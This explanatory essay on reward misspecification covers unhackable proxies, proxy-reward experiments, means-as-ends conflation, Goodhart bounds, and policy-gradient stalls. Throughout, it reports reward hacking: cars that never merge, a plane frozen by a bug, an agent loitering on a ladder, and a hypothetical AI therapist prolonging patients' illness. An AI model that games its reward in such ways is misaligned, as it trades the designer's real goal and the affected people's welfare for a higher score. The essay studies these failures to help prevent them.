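A reward can include everything that matters and still weight it wrongly. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the robot earns 1 for each. Suppose it has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms. It earns more by cleaning the attic and bedroom, a reward of 2 instead of 1, but the owner gets 2.5 instead of 3. If the kitchen were worth only 2 to the owner, the equal weights would do no harm.

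*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests errors in weights and two other kinds of error in proxy rewards. A proxy may use the wrong measure for the right idea, such as average speed when the goal is short journeys. Or its scope may be too narrow, as when a city monitors traffic only on its motorways and pushes the congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated environments. In the first, the learner drove some of the cars on a road. In the second, it set social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it played the Atari game Riverraid, flying a plane over a river, and in the fourth, it gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each proxy, the researchers trained neural networks of different sizes and scored them by the true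 reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
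| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

The third row is the clearest case. Cars from a slip road had to merge onto a highway, and the learner controlled some of the merging cars. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other drivers slightly, while larger networks stopped theirs on the slip road and never merged them.

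A made-up example shows why stopping earns a higher reward. Suppose twenty cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all twenty-one travel at 28 metres per second. If it stays put, the other twenty travel at 30, and the average over all twenty-one cars is 600/21, or about 28.6. Staying put therefore raises the average speed, although the waiting car's passenger never gets home and the average commuting time grows without limit.

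The larger networks found a higher-scoring behaviour that the smaller ones had missed, much as a wider search finds the bad maximum of reward D. In the COVID simulation, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but required strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell abruptly at some network size, so a designer extrapolating from smaller networks would have had no warning.

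A bad policy with a higher proxy score doesn't prove that the maximum is wrong, because an undiscovered policy could score even higher and be good. That seems unlikely in the merging case, but nobody calculated the true maximum of any of the nine proxies. The rows marked "no" are uncertain for the same reason. In Riverraid, the proxy with the shooting penalty rewarded the plane for staying alive and not shooting. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the real game score. But some agents earned a high proxy reward through a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran on.

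Whether the larger networks' behaviour in the insulin case was wrong depends on what the designer wanted. They reduced the patient's risk of a dangerous drop in blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the cost to a poorer patient, at $1,350 for a hospital visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. The larger networks did worse on that measure. Many doctors would presumably call the lower risk the goal and the cost an imperfect proxy.

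Pan and colleagues also varied training length and how finely the learner could control its actions. Longer training on the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although that proxy caused no harm when only the network size changed. Finer control of the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. That drop is hard to attribute to a better search, since the learner found nothing that scored much higher on the proxy.

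They then checked whether their proxies were simply bad by measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even for policies that did badly by the true reward. It was negative only for the merging task with average speed as its proxy. A proxy can therefore track the goal well over the behaviour a designer observes and still give its highest score to bad behaviour the designer has not observed.

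### Means rewarded as ends

Suppose Alice hates the taste of vegetables but chooses them over ice cream to stay healthy. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them instead of looking for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that mistaking a means for an end in this way can be much worse than a small inefficiency.

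Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in the common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the means state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the end state, where the reward is M. After the end state, it always returns to the common state.

Take ε = 0.1 and M = 10. An agent that always tries to move spends 10 steps on average in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns −1 + 10 = 9 in 12 steps, or 0.75 a step. This agrees with the general formula that Marklund and colleagues derive for the best average reward:

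ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.1 × 9 / 1.2 = 0.75.

A person who understands this world will be pleased to see the agent at the means, because the end comes next. The value of a state captures this by adding up the rewards that follow from it under the best policy, minus the policy's average reward of 0.75 at each step. An agent at the end collects 10 and returns to the common state one step later, so the end is worth 10 − 0.75 = 9.25 more than the common state. An agent at the means collects −1 and reaches the end one step later, so the means is worth 1.75 less than the end, or 7.5 more than the common state.

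Now suppose the agent trains on a learned reward that equals these values.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.75 | 1.40 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the means and stay | −1 | 7.5 |

The optimal policy for the learned reward goes to the means and stays there. Its average true reward of −1 is the lowest any policy can get. The learned reward correctly scores the end above the means, but the agent can collect 7.5 at every step at the means and can reach the end only about once every 12 steps.

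Even partial conflation can make the wrong behaviour score highest. Marklund and colleagues define a degree of conflation β, at which the learned reward is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value. With ε = 0.1 and M = 10, the agent stays at the means once β exceeds about 0.22. If the end is rarer and more valuable, with ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, a β of just over 0.011 is enough. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the best policy for the learned reward has an average true reward of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough.

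A common way of learning rewards from people can produce this mistake. People choose between two short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward to their choices, assuming that they judge only what happened in the clips. But people also judge what is likely to happen next. If two clips each show one step from the same starting point, the starting point's reward cancels out, and the choice depends on the values of the two states where the clips end. Given unlimited comparisons of this kind that link all the states, the learned reward for each state equals its value, up to a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

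There is some evidence of this outside the three-state example. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It kept receiving reward at the top of the ladder, and reaching the goal would have ended that reward.

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI therapist treats obsessive handwashing and earns a reward when a patient resists the urge for a minute, because that is progress. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist earns the most reward by arranging one-minute successes indefinitely. They admit that their definition of conflation is probably too strict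 to hold exactly in real settings, and their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example.

Designers who write rewards by hand often deliberately reward intermediate steps, because a learner may never reach a distant goal by chance. In two early cases, a boat circled to hit the same targets and a bicycle circled its destination. Trying to fix a misleading slope can therefore create a wrong maximum, but it doesn't have to. Marklund and colleagues point to work by Knox and colleagues on a reward equal to the advantage of each action, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. This reward also reflects the future, but it leaves the best policies unchanged because an agent can't build up a positive total by loitering. But agents did poorly on a set of test tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

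### What an unhackable proxy would guarantee

One way to try to rule out all these failures is to find an unhackable proxy, which never reverses the goal's ranking of two policies. In the notation of Skalse and colleagues, the set of available policies then contains no pair π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards.

Suppose the robot still earns 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, but its owner now values all three rooms at 1. If the robot must decide for certain whether to clean each room, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another by the proxy and lower by the goal. If the robot can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else, averages 0.5 by both scores. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores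 lower than this by the proxy, at 0, but higher by the goal, at 1.

Both of those robots are fairly useless, but the same problem arises among good policies. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but skips the kitchen scores 2 by both the proxy and the goal. One that always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, scores 1.9 by the proxy and 2.9 by the goal.

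The theorem that Skalse and colleagues prove for the set of all randomising policies also holds for any smaller set that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable over such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy in it the same return. For any fixed margin, the policies whose proxy return is within that margin of the best form such a set.

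The argument is simplest if the learner can pick a policy at random at the start and then keep it. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, one policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. Under each reward, some mixture of these two policies matches the return of any given policy. Suppose the matching mixture for a policy has a 60% chance of the best policy under the first reward and an 80% chance under the second. A mixture with a 70% chance then beats that policy by the first reward and loses to it by the second, so the pair is hackable. The two proportions must therefore be equal for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

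The theorem doesn't rule out useful unhackable proxies over a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. Policies that never randomise form a finite set in the environments they study, which is why the robot's proxy worked at first.

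The theorem also doesn't imply that a hackable proxy has a wrong maximum, as reward B showed. The reversed pair may differ only slightly in value, or may involve policies that no learner would find. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. Unhackability is also incomplete protection, because an unhackable proxy can give equal reward to policies that differ in true reward. In the version without randomness, where the proxy is unhackable, the robot that skips the kitchen still gets the full proxy reward of 2.

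### How much damage a small error can do

Hackability depends on how a reward orders policies, not on the size of its mistakes. *Bounding Goodhart's Law (2018)*, a forum post, examines how bad the best policy for a slightly wrong reward can be. If the error is small everywhere, that policy can't be much worse than the best policy for the true reward.

Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most e for every action in every state, and let γ be the discount factor. The error in a policy's return is then at most

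e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ).

Call this amount b. Let π* be the best policy by the goal and π̂ the best by the proxy. The goal value of π̂ is at least its proxy return minus b. Its proxy return is at least that of π*, because π̂ is the best by the proxy. And the proxy return of π* is at least its goal value minus b. Putting these together,

G(π̂) ≥ G(π*) − 2e / (1 − γ).

If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the return can't exceed 100. An error of at most 0.01 per step can then lower the true return by at most 2. The maximum therefore can't be wrong, in the sense used earlier, if the designer tolerates a loss of 2e/(1 − γ). No smaller bound holds in general. If one action is worth 2e more per step than another, an error of e in each can make them tie, and a perfect optimiser might then choose the worse one for ever.

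A loss of 2 is small compared with 100, but in many tasks the highest possible return is far less than 100. Suppose the only true reward is 1 for finishing a task, which takes 100 steps and ends the run. With γ at 0.99, finishing is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the proxy also gives a mistaken reward of 0.01 for each step that the agent stands still at the start, standing still forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so the agent never starts the task. It loses the entire 0.37, even though the proxy's error is never more than 0.01 and the loss is within the bound.

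The same reasoning reconciles the bound with the result of Marklund and colleagues. Their example uses average reward without discounting, for which the bound is 2e. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which policy is best, so e should be measured with the constant that makes it smallest. At ε = 0.1 and M = 10, the agent starts to stay at the means when β is about 0.22, and e is then about 1.03. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 2.06, and the actual loss is 0.75 − (−1) = 1.75. At ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, a β of only 0.011 makes e about 5.5, while the best possible average is 9.8. The error is large compared with what the agent can earn in a typical step, though small compared with the 1,000 at the end, which the agent seldom reaches.

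A second difficulty is that developers usually don't know e. They can measure a reward model's average error on their examples, but the bound needs its largest error on anything a policy might do. Suppose the true scores for answers to a question run from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores every answer correctly except one worthless answer, which it scores 2 instead of 0. If that answer makes up one in 10,000 of the examples, the average error is only 0.0002, but a policy that maximises the learned reward gives the worthless answer every time. Low average error in training therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss after optimisation.

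A policy that gives an answer k times as often as it appears in the examples can multiply that answer's contribution to the average error by k. Here k is 10,000, so the contribution rises from 0.0002 to 2. A policy that stays close to the examples keeps k small, which is why people stop training early or add a KL penalty, a term that lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting policy.

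A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, another forum post, objects to assuming that the proxy is approximately right. The commenter gives the example of Soviet factories that were rewarded for the number of nails they produced, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails may have been a decent measure of output before anyone rewarded it, but it failed completely for the tiny nails that the reward encouraged. The example is a good reason to doubt that e is small in the cases that matter, though it doesn't refute the bound.

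In an early measured example recounted by Pan and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model in 2020 to write summaries that a learned reward model would score highly. When they optimised too far, people judged the summaries to be worse.

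## Rewards with the right maximum that still teach the wrong behaviour

A reward can avoid every mistake in the previous section and still produce a bad policy. Reward B had its maximum in the right place, yet it led a learner at the second behaviour to the worst of the five. Each training step of a language model changes the probabilities of an enormous number of possible outputs, rather than moving the model to a neighbouring behaviour on its left or right. Whether a reward misleads the model depends on which outputs gain probability first.

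### Which outputs the policy gradient favours

Suppose a language model is learning to prove a theorem. A grader gives a reward of 1 for a complete proof, 0.8 for a proof with a small gap and −1 for anything else. At first, the model writes a complete proof once in 1,000 attempts and a proof with a gap once in 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the complete proof and the proof with a gap are one output each, and that the failures are many different outputs, each very rare.

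The average reward is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 1 − 0.899 × 1 = −0.818.

An output's advantage is its reward minus this average. As before, each output's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with a gap | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.618 | 0.1618 |
| Complete proof | 0.001 | 1 | 1.818 | 0.0018 |
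| Failures | 0.899 | −1 | −0.182 | −0.1636 in total |

The complete proof has the larger advantage, but the logit of the proof with a gap rises 89 times as fast. The two logits would rise equally fast only if the model started out writing complete proofs about 8.8% of the time.

The formula includes the output's probability π because raising the output's logit by a small amount h moves about h × π of probability to it, taken from all the outputs in proportion to their probabilities. This probability used to earn the average reward and now earns the output's own reward, so the policy's average reward rises by about h × π × advantage. Raising the logit of a rare output therefore changes the average very little, however good the output is.

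An output's logit can rise while its probability falls, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Let one unit of training time be 1,000 small steps at a learning rate of 0.001. After about 15 units, the probability of the proof with a gap has risen from 10% to 90%. The complete proof's logit has risen slightly, but its probability has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. It then takes more than 20,000 further units to reach 50%. If the grader had given a reward of −1 to the proof with a gap, as it did to the failures, the complete proof would have reached 50% after roughly 500 units.

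### A middling score for a worthless output

So far, 0.8 has been a fair score for a proof with a gap. Now suppose the gap makes the proof worthless to the designer, so its value under the goal is −1. The complete proof still has the highest reward and the highest goal value, so the maximum is right. Training does not change, because the learner receives only the grader's score.

| | At the start | After 15 units |
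|---|---|---|
| Probability of a proof with a gap | 10% | 90% |
| Probability of a complete proof | 0.1% | 0.011% |
| Average reward | −0.818 | 0.62 |
| Average goal value | −0.998 | −0.9998 |

The reward has risen by about 1.4, which looks like good progress, but the goal value has dropped slightly from an already very low level. So by the earlier definition, the slope misleads policy gradient from this starting policy for any run that stops within the first 20,000 units. In this simple setting, a long enough run would reach the complete proof.

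Shang and colleagues class this as a harmful error in its own right. A designer who checks only that no bad output scores higher than the best one would miss it.

### How long the stall lasts

The length of the stall is easiest to calculate once the failures have disappeared and only two outputs remain. Let p be the probability of the better one, and let Δ be the difference between their rewards. Then p grows at the rate

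2Δ × p² × (1 − p)².

One factor of p arises because the logit of a rare output changes slowly, and the other because a given change in logit affects a rare output's probability very little. The factors of (1 − p) slow the increase in p as it approaches 1.

| Starting probability of the better output | Time to reach 50% if rewards are 0.8 and 1 | Time to reach 50% if rewards are −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
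| 0.1 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 270 | 27 |
| 0.001 | 2,530 | 253 |
| 0.0001 | 25,000 | 2,500 |

If the better output is ten times rarer, the wait is roughly ten times longer. Lowering the other output's score shortens the wait in proportion to the gap between the two scores, even if the lower score is unfair.

Shang and colleagues prove a more general version of this comparison. They consider one best output, which starts with probability p, one mediocre output and a set of bad ones, and bound the time policy gradient takes to get close to the best reward. If the mediocre output gets its fair reward, the time is at least of order p^(−14/13). If it gets the same low reward as the bad ones, the time is at most of order p^(−1). The gap therefore grows without limit as p shrinks.

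The exponent exceeds 1 because the best output loses probability before it gains any. In the proof, its probability falls until the mediocre output has nearly all of the probability. The gradient then nearly vanishes, because every output either has an advantage close to zero or almost never appears.

The ratio between the two bounds grows very slowly as the best output becomes rarer, though. Making that output ten times rarer multiplies one bound by about 12 and the other by 10. The ratio would grow tenfold only if the best output became ten trillion times rarer. These are only bounds, and the real ratio can be much larger, as it was in the proof example.

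The theorem also assumes a policy that already strongly favours the mediocre output. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, its conditions require the bad outputs to start with between 4% and 8% of the probability and the best output to start below about one in a million, so the mediocre output must start above 90%. The model in the proof example, which starts at 10%, shows the same mechanism but falls outside the theorem. Mei and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a policy concentrated on a suboptimal output takes a long time to leave it. They did not explain how a policy becomes that concentrated, and the new theorem explains this only for policies that are already most of the way there.

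A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on the bounds. Shang and colleagues trained simple policies with exact gradients on rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The policies first concentrated their probability on the output with reward 0.8 and stagnated. When the researchers changed only that output's reward, to −1, the policies moved directly to the best output. The rarer the best output was at the start, the larger the difference in training time. The researchers saw similar trends when they estimated the gradients from samples.

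### Outputs that rise and fall together

In a real language model, an update that makes one output more likely also changes the probabilities of others. The calculations above leave this out by giving each output a logit that training can adjust independently of the others.

Shang and colleagues represent the connections with a list of numbers for each output, called its feature vector. An output's logit is the inner product of its feature vector and the policy's parameters, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The inner product of two feature vectors measures how much raising one output's logit changes the other's. If it is positive, the other logit rises, and if it is negative, the other logit falls. Orthonormal feature vectors have length 1 and inner products of zero with each other, which gives the independent logits used so far.

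With general features, the logit of an output y changes at the rate

π(y) × advantage of y × (length of y's feature vector)² + the sum, over every other output z, of π(z) × advantage of z × inner product of z and y.

In the proof example, suppose all feature vectors have length 1 and only the two proofs interact. If their inner product is −0.5, the logit of the complete proof changes at a rate of 0.0018 − 0.5 × 0.1618, or about −0.079. The complete proof's own contribution, 0.0018, is so small that its logit initially falls whenever the inner product is below about −0.011. If the inner product is 0.5, the logit rises at a rate of about 0.083, about 45 times as fast as it would without the interaction.

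A negative inner product can permanently prevent the learner from reaching the best output, rather than just delay it. Shang and colleagues prove that for some starting policies and features, the average reward always stays below that of the mediocre output. In these cases, some parameters would give the best output a probability arbitrarily close to 1, but gradient steps never reach them. The starting policy must make the mediocre output the most likely one and sufficiently favour a bad output over the best.

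When the inner product is positive, learning the mediocre output can help the model reach the best one. Under certain conditions on the feature vectors, the time to reach the best output is again at most of order 1/p, even with a fair reward for the mediocre one. If the two outputs are similar enough, giving the mediocre one a low reward backfires, because updates that discourage it also discourage the best output. The best output then never becomes more likely than the mediocre one.

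To illustrate this, Shang and colleagues trained three policies that started with 5% probability on the best output and 50% on the mediocre one, varying only the inner product between the two outputs. When it was zero, the policy stalled at the mediocre output, and when it was about −1.06, the policy stalled for longer. When it was about +1.06, the policy still drifted towards the mediocre output but went on to the best one without stalling.

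A complete proof and a proof with one gap probably have a lot in common, so learning to write one may well help with the other. A guess and a worked solution may share much less. But nobody can determine these inner products from the text of two answers, so a designer can't easily tell in advance which case applies.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify disagreements between a reward function and the goal by how they affect training, whereas standard measures of reward quality count every disagreement as a defect.

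| Error in the reward | Usual effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful | The maximum is wrong |
| A bad output that is more common than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful | The learner stalls there |
| An output gets the wrong score, but one below the starting average | Benign | Its advantage is negative |
| An output that the starting policy almost never produces gets the wrong score | Benign | Its tiny probability multiplies its advantage |
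| A mediocre output that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial | The learner passes it by |

The third row has an exception, which is that scoring the best output below average would be a serious mistake. Otherwise, the size of an error matters less than whether it puts the score above or below the average. In the proof example, the starting average is −0.818. If the grader gives one worthless answer −0.85 instead of −1, that answer's advantage is still negative and stays negative, because under exact gradients the average only rises. If the grader gives it −0.5, its advantage is positive until the average passes −0.5.

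These labels depend on more than the error itself. A different starting policy changes both the average reward and which outputs are more common than others, and an otherwise beneficial error can be harmful when outputs have similar features. Shang and colleagues apply the categories to language models with an accuracy score that doesn't count benign mistakes and a test of partial credit for half-right answers.

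Their theory assumes a single prompt and a single choice (a bandit problem), so it doesn't cover how training on one question affects the answers to another, or conversations in which a reward arrives after many turns. It also assumes linear softmax policies with fixed features, while a neural network's features change as it trains.

The exact gradients also make policy gradient look more effective than it is in practice, because they include every output, however rare. Developers estimate the gradient from a sample. At the start of training, a sample of 64 attempts at the theorem has only a 6% chance of including a complete proof. Once the probability that an attempt is a complete proof has fallen to 1 in 9,000, the sample's chance of including one is 0.7%. Most updates then contain no direct information about the best output.

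### Correct rankings that teach slowly

A learner can also make little progress because its usual outputs all get nearly the same reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) using reward variance, the average squared difference between an output's reward and the policy's average reward.

Suppose a model gives a right answer half the time and a wrong answer half the time. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank the right answer higher, so both have perfect accuracy and the right maximum. The reward variance is 0.25 with the first reward model and 0.000025 with the second. The formula for two outputs implies that the model learns 100 times more slowly from the second.

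Multiplying the narrow scores by 100 would fix this example. Rescaling helps less if the reward model already uses its full range, but mostly to separate outputs that the policy rarely produces. Scaling all scores to a common range then leaves the scores of the policy's usual outputs just as close together.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for any given improvement is at least of order variance^(−1/3), where the variance is averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The theorem covers policies that generate text one token at a time, including neural networks, so it applies much more widely than the results on mediocre outputs. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. They also prove that, in the simpler case where each output has its own adjustable logit, a policy can improve arbitrarily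 slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model but quickly with an almost completely inaccurate one.

Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using six reward models in turn. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human preferences as the goal. They trained five of the six on different mixtures of data and made the sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale and also trained Pythia directly on ArmoRM's scores. Accuracy here means the share of pairs of the starting model's own outputs that a reward ranks correctly.

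| Reward | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the starting model's outputs | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained on none of its outputs | 0.314 | 59% |
| The goal, with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |
| The goal itself | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed version of the goal raised the goal value much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than the goal itself. This lead was temporary because, with longer training, the gains from a proxy levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking.

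After one pass, improvement in goal value had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is bad, because it comes from only a few reward models, including the squeezed version, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation than either alone, at 0.94.

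Low variance at the start and attraction to a mediocre output are different problems. In the proof example, the starting variance is 0.29 if the proof with a gap gets a fair score, and only 0.004 if it gets −1. Yet the model learns the complete proof sooner with the lower-variance reward. With the fair score, the variance falls during training, to about 0.003 by the time 99.9% of the outputs are proofs with a gap. Checking the variance only before training would therefore not reveal the problem.

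These difficulties arise when training follows the reward's slope in small steps. Best-of-N sampling doesn't use the slope, because it draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are.

### The same reward from different starting policies

Suppose two answers, X and Y, are equally good by the goal. One reward model gives 1 to X and −1 to everything else, and another gives 1 to Y and −1 to everything else. Both have the right maximum. A policy starts with X at 20% and Y at one in a million, with the rest of its probability spread over many rare outputs. Training with the first reward model raises X to 50% in about 3 units of time, while training with the second takes about half a million units to raise Y to 50%. If the starting probabilities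 of X and Y are swapped, the two training times swap as well.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that no ranking of reward models holds for every starting policy. They also found this in experiments that used four publicly available reward models to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that gave the best result, measured by the goal, varied with the language model. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and those gains didn't carry over to the goal.

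### Dead ends in a maze

In the examples so far, a rare output loses to a common one. A misleading slope can also come from the layout of a task, as in Lehman and Stanley's experiment with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot using sensors that detect nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT starts with simple networks, keeps and varies the ones that score best, and gradually adds complexity.

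A network's score, or fitness, is higher the closer the robot finishes to the goal in a straight line. The score is highest at the goal itself, so the maximum is right. But the maze has dead ends that run close to the goal on the wrong side of a wall. For example, a robot might stop in a dead end 20 units from the goal, while the correct route first leads to a point 80 units from the goal. The algorithm would then discard a network that has learned the first half of the correct route, because it scores worse than one that drives into the dead end.

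For comparison, Lehman and Stanley replaced fitness with novelty. A network's novelty is the average distance from its robot's final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, including earlier ones kept in an archive. Once many robots have ended in the same corner, another that ends there gets a low score. Novelty doesn't depend on where the goal is. The researchers checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to know when to stop. They also ran the algorithm with random scores.

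| Maze | Fitness | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

In the medium maze, the dead ends only slowed the search down. The search that rewarded progress towards the goal (fitness) took 56,334 evaluations on average, and the search that rewarded novelty took 18,274. In the hard maze, the fitness search solved the maze in no more runs than random selection did, even though progress towards the goal is the measure most people would pick first.

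Novelty search succeeded partly because the walls left the robots few places to go, so reaching somewhere new usually meant learning to steer around obstacles. With two outer walls gone, a robot could always end somewhere new by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5% of runs. Lehman and Stanley also measured novelty by the robot's final position, which suits a maze. Their experiment is strong evidence that a sensible objective can misdirect a search, but much weaker evidence that ignoring the objective is a good general policy.

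A nearby reward can keep an agent from finding a better one, even without walls. In a classroom exercise in *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), students change the reward for falling into a pit to +5. The agent then ended in the pit in all ten runs, although the goal was still worth more. The pit was closer to the start and ended the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to discover the goal. It therefore learned to prefer the pit, which was the best reward it had found.

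### Penalties that teach an agent to hold back

A reward can also stop a learner from improving by penalising its early attempts. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes an agent that learns to attack a simulated computer network. In one version of the experiment, each invalid action earned a small penalty. The "connect" action lets the agent move through the network and collect rewards, but many of its possible settings are invalid. The agent never learned to use it and chose only actions that were always valid, even though they earned nothing.

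In another version, the environment replaced each invalid action with a random valid one, without a penalty, and the agent earned a total reward of 283. In the penalised version, the agent still took other actions but gave up connecting, which was the action that mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the change altered the effect of an invalid action as well as its penalty. Still, a valid connection incurs no penalty, so an agent that connected correctly would have scored higher than one that never tried.

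Suppose, for example, that "connect" has 20 possible settings. One works and earns 10, and each of the other 19 earns −1. An agent that picks settings at random gets an average of (10 − 19)/20, or −0.45, while a harmless action gets 0. If the agent chooses the kind of action first and the settings second, its early experience favours the harmless action, and it may stop trying to connect before it finds the setting that works. With the same reward and the same best policy, an agent that starts out picking the right setting more than one time in 11 earns more than 0 on average from connecting, so its early experience favours connecting.

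*Delay Constrained Buffer-Aided Relay Selection in the Internet of Things* (2020) describes a similar risk in a system that learns which relay should pass on a data packet. A learner rewarded only for packets that arrived on time was slow to avoid invalid choices. Adding penalties for those choices taught it to avoid them quickly. But if the penalties are too harsh, any action that avoids them can look good enough, and the learner may settle for it before it has learned the value of the best one.

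Penalties don't always discourage exploration. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, in which an agent has to find its way to a goal. It uses Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action, and all the estimates start at zero. If the agent gets 1 at the goal and nothing before, the estimates stay at zero and it wanders at random until it reaches the goal by accident. If it instead gets −1 for every step until it arrives, the estimate for each action it tries goes down, so untried actions look better and it explores much more systematically. Both rewards have the right maximum. Unlike the network attacker, which could avoid its penalties by choosing something harmless, this agent can stop its penalties only by reaching the goal.

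## How to tell which fault a misbehaving system has

Asha's and Ben's tax returns looked the same, although Asha had found her best income and Ben had stopped too early. Similarly, a learner that behaves badly may have reached a wrong maximum or got stuck on the way to a right one, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. But a developer, unlike a tax authority, can score behaviours the learner never tried, restart the learner from a different starting point, or replace it with a stronger one.

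### Scoring the intended behaviour

The easiest test is to compare the proxy return of the intended behaviour with that of the learned behaviour. If the learned behaviour scores at least as high, the maximum is at fault, because even a perfect optimiser would gain nothing by switching to the intended behaviour. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the slope is at fault, because the learner did not reach a higher return that was available.

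Under reward A, the learner stops at the fourth behaviour, which scores 5, while the intended fifth behaviour scores only 2. Under reward B, a learner stuck at the first behaviour scores 3, although the fifth would score 6.

The designer needs an example of the intended behaviour that the reward function can score, such as a human demonstration or a correct answer. A mediocre example can make a correct maximum look wrong. Under reward B, for instance, the third behaviour would score 1 if used as the example, while the learner's behaviour scores 3.

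The test can also miss a wrong maximum. In the example at the end of the first section, labelled reward E here, the five behaviours earn 3, 2, 1, 6 and 4. A learner stuck at the first behaviour earns 3, less than the 4 for the intended fifth behaviour, so the test correctly identifies a misleading slope. But the maximum is also wrong, because the fourth behaviour earns 6. The test misses this because it compares only the first and fifth behaviours.

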